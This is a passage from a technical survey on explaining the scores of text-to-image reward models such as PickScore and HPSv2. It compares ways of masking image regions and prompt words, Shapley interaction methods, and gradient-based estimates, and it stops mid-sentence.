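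Filling each region with its own average color hides even less. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of coloring removed segments by measuring how much an image classifier's output changes as more segments are removed. White, black, four other fixed colors and a random color for each segment all hid more information from the classifier than the segments' own averages did. The gap grew as the segments got smaller, because a small segment is nearly uniform in color, so its average is close to the original. An average over the whole picture or over the training data avoids this problem.

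Other simple fills are meant to look less artificial. *IBO* (2024), a paper on microscope images of tissue, describes one that gives each missing pixel a random value from the image's own range of intensities, and another that combines the surrounding pixels and adds noise. Either fill could itself lower an image reward model's score, because people tend to dislike visible noise in a picture.

The color used to cover a region can also affect the score. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, trained image inpainting models on the choices of nine reward models and found that HPSv2 tends to favor bright lighting, vivid colors and rich detail, while PickScore tends to favor the opposite. A dark gray patch may therefore lower the HPSv2 score partly because it is dark and plain, and the same patch could raise the score from PickScore.

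Training can make a reward model less sensitive to such differences. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training the Arena reward model on pictures with random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation, and with added pixel noise but no added blur.

### Blur and kernel size

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels in an area around it, called the kernel. SHAP's *Explain PyTorch MobileNetV2 using the Partition explainer* uses a kernel of 128 by 128 pixels on pictures of 224 by 224, so each average covers an area about a third the size of the picture.

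Suppose such a picture shows a black ball, 40 pixels wide, in front of a white wall. An 8 by 8 kernel changes only the few pixels on either side of the ball's edge, so the ball is still easy to recognize. A 128 by 128 kernel averages 16,384 pixels at the ball's center, and only about 1,260 of them belong to the ball. The ball becomes a faint smudge, 8 percent darker than the wall at its center. A ball 200 pixels wide would stay black at its center, because the kernel fits inside it. Even a large kernel leaves the color and broad shape of a large object, and *IBO* criticizes blur for obscuring information without eliminating it.

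Blur strengths differ widely between studies. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) uses a Gaussian blur, which gives nearby pixels more weight, and sets its standard deviation to 10 pixels. SHAP's 128 by 128 kernel spreads each pixel about as widely as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 37 pixels.

The kernel also has to suit the size at which the reward model processes the picture. PickScore and HPSv2 shrink pictures to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding them. Blurring a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture with a 128 by 128 kernel is then like blurring the shrunken picture with a 28 by 28 kernel, which could leave many objects recognizable.

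### Classical inpainting

SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* offers two classical inpainting algorithms, inpaint_telea and inpaint_ns, as alternatives to blur. Telea's algorithm works inward from the edge of the gap and gives each missing pixel a weighted average of the known pixels nearby. inpaint_ns uses the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow to continue lines of equal brightness from the surroundings into the gap. Both work well for scratches and small gaps, but neither can generate new content such as a brick or a face. In a large gap they leave a smooth smear, which a reward model could penalize in the same way as blur.

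Both algorithms also fill removed regions by spreading the colors of the pixels that remain. To measure the value of the bicycle alone, the method removes everything else, so the algorithm fills the wall with streaks of the bicycle's red, black and silver. When the whole picture is removed, there are no colors to spread, so the empty-input score needs a separate rule, such as filling the picture with its average color.

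### Generative inpainting

A generative inpainter fills the removed regions with content that fits the surroundings, so the reward model receives a complete image. The content can differ each time, so v(S) is an average over samples, as it is when words are sampled.

The evidence that generative fills improve attributions comes from image classifiers. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) adds a generative inpainter to three attribution methods, including LIME, and leaves the rest of each method unchanged. All three then located objects more accurately and did better on deletion tests, and their maps varied less when the settings changed. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, a method with generative fills also beat an earlier one in a pixel-removal test. But the test also used a generative model to fill the removed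 pixels, which may have favored that method.

An inpainter can also put back the object that the method is trying to remove. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) notes that automatic segmentation often leaves a thin strip of the object outside the mask, which can lead the inpainter to redraw the object. In one example, the object was still visible after inpainting and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Widening the mask by 8 pixels removed the object, and the confidence fell sharply. A text prompt can cause the same problem. An inpainter given the prompt "a red bicycle against a brick wall" will probably draw another red bicycle.

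Shapley values are especially demanding of the removal method, because about half their weight falls on pictures with more than half of their regions missing. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw removed patches as the classifier's second choice of object. It stops at 50 percent of the picture, beyond which the generator often just added another object. Leave-one-out effects avoid this problem if each region is small.

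Generative inpainting is also slow if it has to run for every masked picture. *Inpainting Insights* inpaints each region in advance and pastes the fills into the masked pictures. With LIME's default of 50 regions and 1,000 masked pictures, this takes 50 inpaintings instead of 1,000. However, the inpainter draws each fill while the neighboring regions are still visible. If an object covers several regions, the inpainter can use the visible ones to redraw the missing one, so the pasted fills may together show most of the object.

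### When the reward model treats blur as a defect

Blurring a region can lower a reward model's score because the blur itself is a defect, whatever the region shows. Annotators who compare pictures for a reward model judge how good the pictures look as well as what they show, and they often reject blurred ones. An image classifier, by contrast, is trained to name what a picture shows, and blurring a dog doesn't change the correct label.

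Here is an example with invented scores. The region is a strip of brick wall next to the bicycle.

| Version of the picture | Score | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 21.0 | – |
| Strip blurred | 20.2 | 0.8 |
| Strip inpainted with other plausible bricks | 20.9 | 0.1 |

The drop of 0.1 measures how much better these bricks are than plausible substitutes, not how much the score depends on having bricks there at all, since the inpainted picture has them too. The drop of 0.8 from blurring the bricks combines the loss of something the prompt requested with the penalty for a blurred patch, and the two scores aren't enough to separate these effects. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a drop of 0.8 means the odds are about 2.2 to 1 that a judge would prefer the original to the blurred version. That prediction may be accurate, because people do prefer sharp pictures, but it does little to explain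 why the wall raises the picture's score.

Some evidence suggests that reward models penalize blur. In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models on pairs of a normal picture and a damaged one. They made some of the damaged pictures by simulating poor focus or motion blur, and others by masking a face, hand or other body part and having an inpainting model draw a distorted version. The table shows how often each model scored the normal picture higher.

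| Model | Ties left out | Ties counted as errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HPSv2.1 | 93.5% | 67.3% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 92.5% | 69.6% |
| PickScore | 89.6% | 83.8% |
| ImageReward | 81.8% | 63.5% |
| CLIP, without preference training | 68.4% | 34.4% |

The four models trained to predict people's preferences or aesthetic ratings detected the damage much more often than plain CLIP did. The table combines the results for blur and distorted bodies, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to blur alone.

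In a Shapley calculation, the blur penalty becomes a bonus for every sharp region. Suppose the loss of sharpness alone lowers the score by 4 points when the whole picture is blurred, and by proportionally less when only part of it is. Each patch in a 14 by 14 grid then gets about 0.02 points for being sharp, regardless of its content, much as every token got 0.02 points for length in the earlier text example. If the units are objects, a wall that fills half the picture gets 2 points. In a real picture the bonus would also depend on texture, because blurring bricks or leaves removes a lot of detail, while blurring a clear sky removes hardly any. The map may then show where the fine detail is, and a reader could mistake it for a map of which content matters most to the score.

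Blur can also hide real faults. Suppose a deformed hand lowers a picture's score by 0.5 points, and a blurred patch of the same size would lower it by the same amount. Blurring the hand then leaves the score unchanged, so the hand's leave-one-out effect is zero. If an inpainter redraws the hand correctly, the score rises by 0.5, and the hand's effect is −0.5. Inpainting is therefore better for finding what spoils a picture, provided the inpainter can redraw the faulty region correctly. Chen and colleagues' damaged pictures show that inpainting can also introduce new defects.

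### The case for blur

Blur still has advantages. A blurred patch is usually close in color to its surroundings, so its border is less abrupt than a gray rectangle's. The networks underlying reward models were also trained on many photographs, and photographs commonly have parts out of focus, so a partly blurred picture probably resembles their training data more than one with a gray hole does.

Blurring a region adds no new content to the image. If an inpainter replaces a plain wall with an ivy-covered one, and the reward model scores ivy highly, the change in score reflects the added ivy as well as the removed wall. Blurring is also repeatable, whereas a generative inpainter may draw ivy on one run and a window on the next.

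Blurring is also faster than inpainting. A developer can blur the whole picture once and copy the blurred pixels into every masked version, but inpainting has to start again for each set of kept regions. In SHAP's ResNet50 example, explaining two pictures took 10 seconds with Telea inpainting and 100 evaluations per picture, and 17 seconds with blur and 5,000 evaluations per picture. Start-up time probably accounts for part of those 10 seconds, but the difference in time per evaluation is still large. SHAP recommends 300 to 500 evaluations for a reasonably detailed map.

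A developer could use blur to produce the full map and then inpaint only the regions with the largest shares. If blurring a region changes the score but inpainting it does not, the model may be responding to the region's sharpness, or to a kind of content that the inpainter has restored. The developer could usually tell whether the content is back by looking at the inpainted picture.

### Choosing the regions

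The simplest regions are square patches. An older method, occlusion, slides a patch across the picture and records how much the output falls at each position. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes the steps and adds a correction based on how ordinary each masked picture looks. The patches can overlap, so the recorded drops don't add up to a fixed total. Patches in a grid without overlaps are suitable units for a Shapley calculation. The grid can also line up with the patches that PickScore's and HPSv2's image encoders use, so that none of those patches is partly covered. But a grid, like SHAP's axis-aligned tree, divides the picture without regard to its content.

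Superpixels, the regions of similar color that LIME uses, follow edges better, but LIME's explanation depends on the algorithm that forms them. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tried four algorithms on biological images and compared the regions LIME marked as relevant with areas a person had marked. LIME's marked regions varied strongly between algorithms. Quick-Shift, which LIME uses, agreed least with the human markings, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that superpixels also work poorly in noisy pictures or when one object partly covers another, and it lets users draw the regions themselves.

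Region size also involves a trade-off. Gu and colleagues use 64 superpixels and note that small regions can split a piece of evidence, while large ones merge parts of objects with the background. If a wheel is split into six pieces, removing any one may barely change the score, although removing all six would change it a lot. Any of these regions can also be the lowest level of a partition tree.

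### Objects as units in PixelSHAP

PixelSHAP, Goldshmidt's method for vision-language models, masks whole objects. One network finds the objects and draws boxes around them, and a second, Segment Anything, traces their outlines. PixelSHAP then masks different combinations of objects and runs the vision-language model on each masked picture with the same question. Its value function is the similarity between vector representations of the original answer and the new one.

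Goldshmidt compared three ways of covering an object. An exact mask follows the object's outline, so it leaves a recognizable silhouette. A rectangular box hides the silhouette but can also cover neighboring objects. The third uses the box but leaves neighboring objects inside it visible.

For each photograph in the test, GPT-4o wrote a question about one object and named the object. The table shows how often PixelSHAP gave that object the largest share.

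| Model | Exact outline | Box | Box with neighbors visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.3% | 43.9% | 49.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision | 49.8% | 50.8% | 52.7% |

Always choosing the most central object would have been right 37.5 percent of the time, and always choosing the largest 22.7 percent. The third mask did best for every model, although its lead over the exact outline for LLaVA is within the margin of error. The plain box changed the models' answers the most, but it found the right object less often than the third mask. So a larger change in output doesn't mean a mask is more accurate, because the mask may just have covered more of the picture.

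As with ShapBPT's overlap metrics, a correct attribution would count against the method if the model relied on something other than the expected object.

A developer could apply this design to a reward model by replacing answer similarity with the model's score. Silhouettes would probably affect the score too, since a bicycle-shaped hole may still match the word "bicycle" in the prompt. PixelSHAP masks only the objects it detects, so everything else stays in place even in the empty input, and the effect of a beautiful sky or a botched wall becomes part of the empty-input score. Making the background another unit that can be masked would solve this.

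### Published region maps of image reward models

Few published maps show which regions drive an image reward model's score, and no published study seems to compute Shapley values over image regions for PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3 or ImageReward. Most of the available maps use gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes to pixels and don't require masking.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SGA-Flow-GRPO*, computed gradient maps for PickScore and ImageReward. The largest values were often in regions unrelated to the prompt, although the researchers had expected large values on the objects it named. A gradient shows where a small change would alter the score most, which can be a different region from the one that contributed most to the score. The paper illustrates the pattern with example images but doesn't report how common it is.

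*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) shows Grad-CAM heat maps for a model that extends PickScore and gives separate scores for aesthetics, match with the prompt, and detail. For aesthetics, the model focused on prompt words about color and light, such as "pink" and "bright". For detail, it focused on words for objects, such as "alpaca" and "machine". The highlighted image regions tended to correspond to these words. The maps are plausible, but nobody tested them by masking the highlighted regions to see whether the score fell.

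Soydaner and Wagemans (2024), in *Unveiling the factors of aesthetic preferences with explainable AI*, trained models to predict a picture's overall aesthetic rating from ratings of its attributes, and used SHAP to divide the prediction among those attributes rather than among image regions. The models never received the picture itself, so no part of it had to be masked.

Developers who want to reward or penalize parts of an image during training usually get maps of those parts from sources other than the reward model. *ToPO* (2026) lists pretrained vision models, object annotations and masks as the usual sources, and *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026) adds attention maps and maps of visible defects. These maps can be useful for training, but they don't explain the reward model's score.

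In the closest study to use blur, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the points scored in Atari games from four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels. They then blurred one area at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. They report that Shapley values performed poorly in their setting but give no figures. The blur maps highlighted the ball in Breakout and the score display in Seaquest, which suggested that the Seaquest network was detecting changes in the displayed number. When they erased the display from both games, the Breakout predictions stayed the same but the Seaquest predictions became much noisier, as the maps had suggested. These networks learned from game points and not from people's opinions of pictures, so nothing in their training would have taught them to penalize blur as a defect.

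## Dividing a score between prompt words and image regions

A map of image regions is computed with the prompt held fixed, so it can't show which words made a region matter. A red car may raise a picture's score mainly because the prompt includes the words "red car", and the same car might add much less if "red" were removed. To measure this dependence, an attribution method has to mask the prompt's words as well as the picture's regions.

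### The interaction of a word and a region

This example uses invented scores for a picture of a red car with the prompt "a red car on a beach". The two units are the word "red" and the region showing the car, and everything else stays in place.

| Units kept | Score |
| --- | --- |
| neither | 20.0 |
| the word "red" only | 19.4 |
| the car region only | 20.4 |
| both | 21.6 |

With the car hidden, adding "red" lowers the score by 0.6, because the prompt now asks for something red and the picture shows nothing red. With the car visible, adding the word raises the score by 1.2. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

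v(both) − v(word) − v(region) + v(neither) = 21.6 − 19.4 − 20.4 + 20.0 = 1.8

Starting from the car gives the same number, since the car adds 2.2 points with the word present and 0.4 without it.

As with two words of an answer, the Shapley value gives each unit its separate effect, −0.6 for the word and 0.4 for the region, plus half of the interaction:

- "red": −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3
- car region: 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3

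A heat map would show the word in a faint color and the car in a strong one. It would not show the interaction, which is larger than the two shares combined (1.6 points). Very different reward models can produce the same map, as the next table shows.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Word only | 19.4 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| Region only | 20.4 | 21.3 | 20.4 |
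| Both | 21.6 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| **Share of "red"** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| **Share of the car** | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| **Interaction** | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Model A is the original example. Model B gives the car 1.3 points whether or not the prompt says "red", so it doesn't connect the word to the car, but its shares are the same as Model A's.

Model C is Model A with an extra point for any prompt that contains "red". Human choices between pictures for the same prompt can't distinguish the two models, because those choices leave the prompt constant undetermined, yet the word's share is four times as large in Model C. The interaction is the same in both models. It is the difference between two pictures' scores under one prompt minus the same difference under another prompt, so any bonus that depends only on the prompt or only on the picture cancels.

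With more than two units, the interaction of a pair depends on which other units are present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all sets S of the other units:

I_ij = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

These weights add up to the same total for every size of S. The Banzhaf interaction index uses the same second bracket but weights every set equally, so most of the total weight falls on sets with about half of the units.

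### Masking words and patches together

The joint masking of words and image patches goes back to MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank designed to detect models that ignore one of their two inputs. A model might, for instance, answer "two" to every question that begins with "How many", whatever the picture shows. MM-SHAP replaces masked words with a mask token and sets masked patches to zero. It keeps the numbers of words and patches similar, usually with 16 patches, and computes the text's percentage from the absolute values of the shares:

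textual share = Σ_words |φ| / (Σ_words |φ| + Σ_patches |φ|)

By this measure, CLIP used image and text about equally. Of two other image-text models, LXMERT relied more on the image, while versions of ALBEF relied more on the text. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) extended the method to four vision-language models that generate text. The text contributed more than the image in every task examined. HPSv3 starts from a model of this general type, but its training on human preferences may have changed the balance.

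The textual share doesn't show whether the model compares the text with the picture. In the example above, the share is 19 percent for both Model A and Model B, but only Model A connects the word to the car. Model C predicts the same human choices between pictures as Model A, but its share is 50 percent.

### An exact division between two players

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use a much smaller game with two players, the whole image and the whole text. Their method, VTRACE, explains the responses of vision-language models, and its value function is the log probability of a fixed response. It replaces the image tokens, the text tokens or both with padding and records how far the log probability falls each time. With D for these drops, the Shapley values are

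φ_image = ½ (D_image + D_both − D_text)

φ_text = ½ (D_text + D_both − D_image)

In the car example, if the region stood for the whole image and the word for the whole text, the drops would be D_image = 2.2, D_text = 1.2 and D_both = 1.6. The formulas then give 1.3 and 0.3, as before. The drops also give the interaction, D_image + D_text − D_both = 1.8, which VTRACE does not use.

VTRACE uses the Shapley values of the image and the text to correct its scores for individual tokens. It first estimates these scores from the network's internal signals, but such estimates tend to rank text above image patches. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two earlier methods placed no image patches among their ten most important tokens. VTRACE multiplies all the image scores by one factor, so that the ratio of the image total to the text total matches the ratio of the two Shapley values.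 In the dog example, this put seven patches in the top ten. The factor doesn't change how the patches rank against each other, so it can't correct a map that highlights the wrong part of the picture.

On six visual reasoning benchmarks, restoring the tokens VTRACE ranked highest brought the response's probability back faster than earlier methods' top-ranked tokens did, and removing them made it fall faster. These gains come from the whole method, which also includes a new way of tracing influence through the model's reasoning, so they don't show how much the two-player division helped.

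The division would need only four scores from a reward model, but the rescaling assumes that both totals are positive, which could easily be false for a reward score. For example, a beautiful picture that ignores its prompt might score higher with the prompt masked. The text's total could then be negative, making the rescaling factor meaningless.

### Interactions for every word and patch

Several newer methods report the interactions themselves. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) estimates the Shapley interaction index for every word-patch pair. In two examples with CLIP, it compares a correct caption with one describing a different object. The patches showing the object, such as a banana, interacted positively with the correct caption and negatively with the wrong one. Positive interactions made up 57 and 60 percent of the total interaction strength for the correct captions, and 47 and 50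 percent for the wrong ones.

Published interaction values aren't always on the same scale. Wang and Wang's definition includes an extra factor of one half, so it would give 0.9 for "red" and the car, but their sampling formula leaves the factor out and would give 1.8.

FIxLIP, from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, fits a regression with a term for every unit and every pair:

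v(S) ≈ e₀ + Σ_{i in S} e_i + Σ_{pairs i, j in S} e_ij

It fits the terms to randomly masked inputs that keep each unit with probability p. Setting p above one half makes the inputs more complete and so closer to the training data. The fit is exact for the car example, with e₀ = 20.0 and terms of −0.6 for the word, 0.4 for the region and 1.8 for the pair.

Adding p times each interaction to both of its units also turns the regression back into an ordinary heat map. With p = 0.5, this gives 0.3 and 1.3 again. With p = 0.7, it gives 0.66 and 1.66, which add up to 2.32 instead of the total of 1.6, because each unit receives more than half of the interaction.

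Baniecki and colleagues use CLIP's separate encoders to reduce computation. They encode a thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions, then pair each image with each caption, which gives a million scores from 2,000 encodings. This made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. The same method should work for PickScore and HPSv2, which also have separate encoders, but not for ImageReward or HPSv3.

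To test FIxLIP, Baniecki and colleagues joined four pictures into one and wrote prompts naming one to four of the objects shown. They measured how much of each explanation linked the words to the right pictures. On this measure, a perfect explanation scores 1 and random values score 0.25.

| Explanation of CLIP | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
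| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The Shapley values could hardly have done well on this test, because they give each patch a single number, which can't link the patch to "dog" and separate it from "clock". Heat maps in general have this limit, even when the Shapley values behind them are exact.

An interaction can also reveal that a model matched the text and image for the wrong reason. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch containing the printed word "dollar".

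The main practical difficulty is the number of pairs. A picture with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, of which 5,880 join a word to a patch. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which fits decision trees to a sample of scores and then calculates the interactions exactly from the trees. ProxySHAP used 2,048 model runs to explain a prediction of the image-text encoder SigLIP-2. Where the trees fit badly, the interactions will be wrong. A correction is available, but its sampling noise grows with the number of units, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 units. ProxySHAP seems the most practical approach for a slow model such as HPSv3, though only with large regions and phrases as units.

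None of these studies tested its method on a reward model.

| Method | What it divides the output into | Models tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MM-SHAP | words and patches, then a textual share | CLIP, LXMERT, ALBEF, later four text-generating models |
| VTRACE | image total and text total, used to rescale token scores | Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 |
| MultiSHAP | pairs of a word and a patch | CLIP, ViLT, GestaltMML |
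| FIxLIP | single units and all pairs | CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP-2 |
| ProxySHAP | single units, pairs or larger groups | CLIP, SigLIP-2 and models for other data |

PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so the methods should transfer to them easily, but the findings may not, because training on preferences changes what the encoders respond to.

### How well reward models check a prompt

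Su and colleagues tested the reward models themselves. They gave each model a right and a wrong caption for the same picture, where the wrong caption had a misplaced object or one of several other kinds of error. The table shows how often each model scored the right caption higher; guessing would give 50 percent. The last column shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they say HPSv3 was built from, before any training on preferences.

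| Error in the wrong caption | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds an object or attribute | 96.1% | 81.6% | 91.9% | 79.9% | 98.3% |
| Swaps attributes between objects | 83.9% | 64.9% | 67.0% | 72.1% | 95.7% |
| Rearranges the same things | 56.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% | 66.9% | 83.4% |
| Wrong position | 52.0% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 85.9% | 97.0% |
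| Wrong number of objects | 55.6% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 62.7% | 70.5% |

The three older models usually detected an added object, but they performed close to chance on arrangement, position and number. HPSv3 did better on those, but it did worse on every test in the table than the model it was trained from. Training on preferences had raised its accuracy at predicting human choices from 56.6 to 66.8 percent. Su and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data, where two pictures for the same prompt usually differ in style and quality as well as in content, so a model can predict many choices without closely comparing the pictures with the prompt.

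*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) reported similar results with pairs built by changing spatial relations in a prompt. ImageReward was right 47.9 percent of the time, PickScore 50.9 percent and HPSv3 65.2 percent. GPT-5 reached 89.0 percent, so the pairs were not impossibly hard.

Other evidence suggests that part of the score depends on the picture alone. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 favor attractive faces whatever the caption. More detailed captions written by a language model removed the bias in ImageReward. This fits Ban and colleagues' account that ImageReward's annotators rated how well a picture matched its prompt, and that ImageReward gives this match more weight than PickScore does.

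*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example of the consequences. When a prompt asked for a "black and white film aesthetic", HPSv3 scored a picture that ignored this request higher (10.95) than one that followed it (9.28).

### Reading a word's share as evidence of a check

A large share for the word "left" doesn't show that the reward model's score depends on the object's position. If "left" adds 0.8 points wherever the object is, it gets the same positive share for a correct picture and for its mirror image. A word can therefore get a large share even when the model does no better than guessing on the tests above.

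A positive interaction is better evidence, but it can still mislead. Suppose the prompt is "a red car beside a white house", and a model rewards "red" if anything in the picture is red. For a correct picture, the interaction map links "red" to the car, as it would for a model that checked which object was red. Only a picture with a white car and a red house distinguishes the two models, because the first model's map then links "red" to the house. Checking that the car is the red object involves at least three units ("red", "car" and the car region), and a method limited to pairs doesn't measure their joint effect.

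Su and colleagues' tests also need some care because they compare two prompts for one picture, and the undetermined constant can differ between prompts. Here are invented scores for a picture of a dog to the left of a chair and for its mirror image.

| Prompt | Dog on the left | Dog on the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "a dog to the left of a chair" | 21.0 | 20.6 |
| "a dog to the right of a chair" | 21.5 | 21.9 |

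For each prompt, the model ranks the pictures correctly. But it scores the "right" caption higher than the "left" one for both pictures, so it would get only 50 percent on a test with one picture and two captions. Some of the low accuracies may reflect differences between prompts that never matter when a developer ranks pictures for a single prompt. The black-and-white example doesn't have this problem, since both pictures had the same prompt.

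As a remedy, Su and colleagues added about 37,000 pairs, each with one picture and two captions, to a smaller model's training data. The model's average accuracy on the visual tests rose from 78.4 to 85.3 percent, and it predicted human choices no less accurately than before. Such pairs also train the model on how scores should differ between prompts, so a word's share of the score would be less arbitrary.

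For any reward model, a developer can check a single word with four scores, as in the dog table. Adding the scores for the two correct pairings and subtracting those for the two wrong ones gives 21.0 + 21.9 − 20.6 − 21.5 = 0.8. This applies the interaction formula to complete prompts and pictures, so it needs no masking. A result near zero would mean that the score difference between the two pictures is nearly the same whether the prompt contains "left" or "right", even if the word's share is large.

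## Estimates from gradients and attention

Most of the methods so far run the reward model on many masked inputs. A developer who has the model's weights can instead use quantities from inside the network, such as gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes, or attention weights, which control how information moves between words. These quantities take little compute to obtain, but they measure something different from a Shapley value.

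### The first-order estimate

Wu and colleagues' measure of a token's influence, the fall in reward when the padding token's embedding replaces the token's own, can be written as

I_i = r(E) − r(E with e_pad in place of e_i)

where E is the list of all the embeddings and e_i is the embedding of token i. Measuring this directly takes one extra score per token, or 301 scores for an answer of 300 tokens.

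A Taylor expansion replaces all this scoring with one calculation. If e_i moves by a small step d, the score changes by about g_i · d, where g_i is the gradient of the score with respect to e_i. Replacing the token with padding is the step d = e_pad − e_i, so

r(E with e_pad in place of e_i) ≈ r(E) + g_i · (e_pad − e_i)

and therefore

I_i ≈ g_i · (e_i − e_pad)

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the tokens, so the estimate takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the answer is.

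The approximation omits the curvature of the score. The first missing term is −½ (e_i − e_pad)ᵀ H_i (e_i − e_pad), where H_i is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to e_i, and higher-order terms follow. These terms are negligible for tiny steps, but replacing a word with padding isn't a tiny step. Suppose the score rises by 1.6 points as a token's embedding moves in a straight line from padding to "helpful", with the whole rise in the first half of the move. The score is flat at the word, so the estimate is 0 although the true effect is 1.6. If the score instead rises mostly near the word, the estimate is too large.

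Wu and colleagues don't report how large these errors are. Neither the version of their paper published at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026 nor a revision from October 2026 compares the estimates with the rewards after actually replacing tokens. A developer could make this comparison by replacing a few dozen tokens one at a time and scoring the results.

### A leave-one-out effect, not a Shapley value

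Even without curvature errors, the estimate would give each token's leave-one-out effect. In the guidebook answer, those effects are −1.8, +0.2 and +0.8, which sum to −0.8 instead of 0.6.

A gradient method cannot reproduce those effects because they come from deleting words, and it keeps every position filled. With the mask-token scores from the same example, the leave-one-out effects are −0.7, +0.2 and +0.8, which sum to 0.3, while the total is 1.4. A perfect first-order estimate would give "not" its leave-one-out effect of −0.7, about four times its Shapley value of −0.17 with the same masking.

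Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formula in *Grad2Reward* but justify it differently. They explain the verdict, "True" or "False", of a language model that judges whether an answer meets a criterion. They attribute the log probability of the verdict to the tokens and use a vector of zeros as the filler, so each token's number is g_i · e_i. They expand the log probability in all the embeddings at once and find that the sum of these numbers approximates the full log probability minus its value when every embedding is zero.

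So each number approximates one token's leave-one-out effect, and the sum of the numbers approximates the total. Both approximations are exact if the score is linear in the embeddings. If the tokens interact, the leave-one-out effects usually don't sum to the total, and then at least one approximation is inexact.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient at the full answer describes the score only near the full answer. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient over a path that leads from a starting point to the real input. If b is the list of starting vectors, the share of token i is

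IG_i = (e_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(b + t(E − b)) dt

where t runs from 0 at the starting point to 1 at the full answer, and g_i is now the gradient at each point along the way.

The shares add up exactly to r(E) − r(b). This property, called completeness, corresponds to the efficiency axiom and follows from the chain rule. When t increases by a small amount dt, every embedding moves by (e_i − b_i) dt, so the score changes by the sum over all tokens of g_i · (e_i − b_i) dt. Adding up these changes along the path gives the total change in the score, r(E) − r(b).

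The guidebook answer shows what the averaging does. Suppose that replacing words with blank vectors gives the same eight scores as deleting them, and that the score changes linearly as one word fades in while the others stay fixed. The table shows the first-order estimate for each word at three points on the path.

| Words faded in | not | very | helpful | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (blank answer) | −0.20 | +0.20 | +1.80 | 1.80 |
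| 50% | −0.95 | +0.25 | +1.35 | 0.65 |
| 100% (full answer) | −1.80 | +0.20 | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| **Average over the whole path** | **−0.97** | **+0.23** | **+1.33** | **0.60** |

The first row contains the effects of adding each word alone, and the third contains the leave-one-out effects. The averages are the Shapley values.

This match depends on the straight-line assumption, which a real network will not satisfy. The vector for a half-faded "helpful" matches no word in the vocabulary, so the path passes through inputs unlike the training data, and the score can curve anywhere along it. The integrated gradients shares still add up to the right total, but they generally differ from the Shapley values.

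Software approximates the integral with an average over a number of points. With 50 points, the calculation takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes for an answer of any length, while sampling methods often need thousands of scores. The gap between the sum of the shares and r(E) − r(b) shows how much error the approximation introduced, but a small gap doesn't show that the starting point was sensible.

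Completeness holds for every starting point, but the total and the shares depend on which one is used. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer may choose any starting point and say they use zeros for simplicity. A unit that matches the starting point gets a share of zero, because e_i − b_i is zero. With a black starting image, for example, a bicycle's black tires get no credit even if the score depends on them. A white starting image allows the tires to get credit but gives none to white pixels.

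### Training with gradient credit

Wu and colleagues tested their estimates by training language models on them. A process reward model gave each reasoning step a reward R_s, and they adjusted it for each token in the step:

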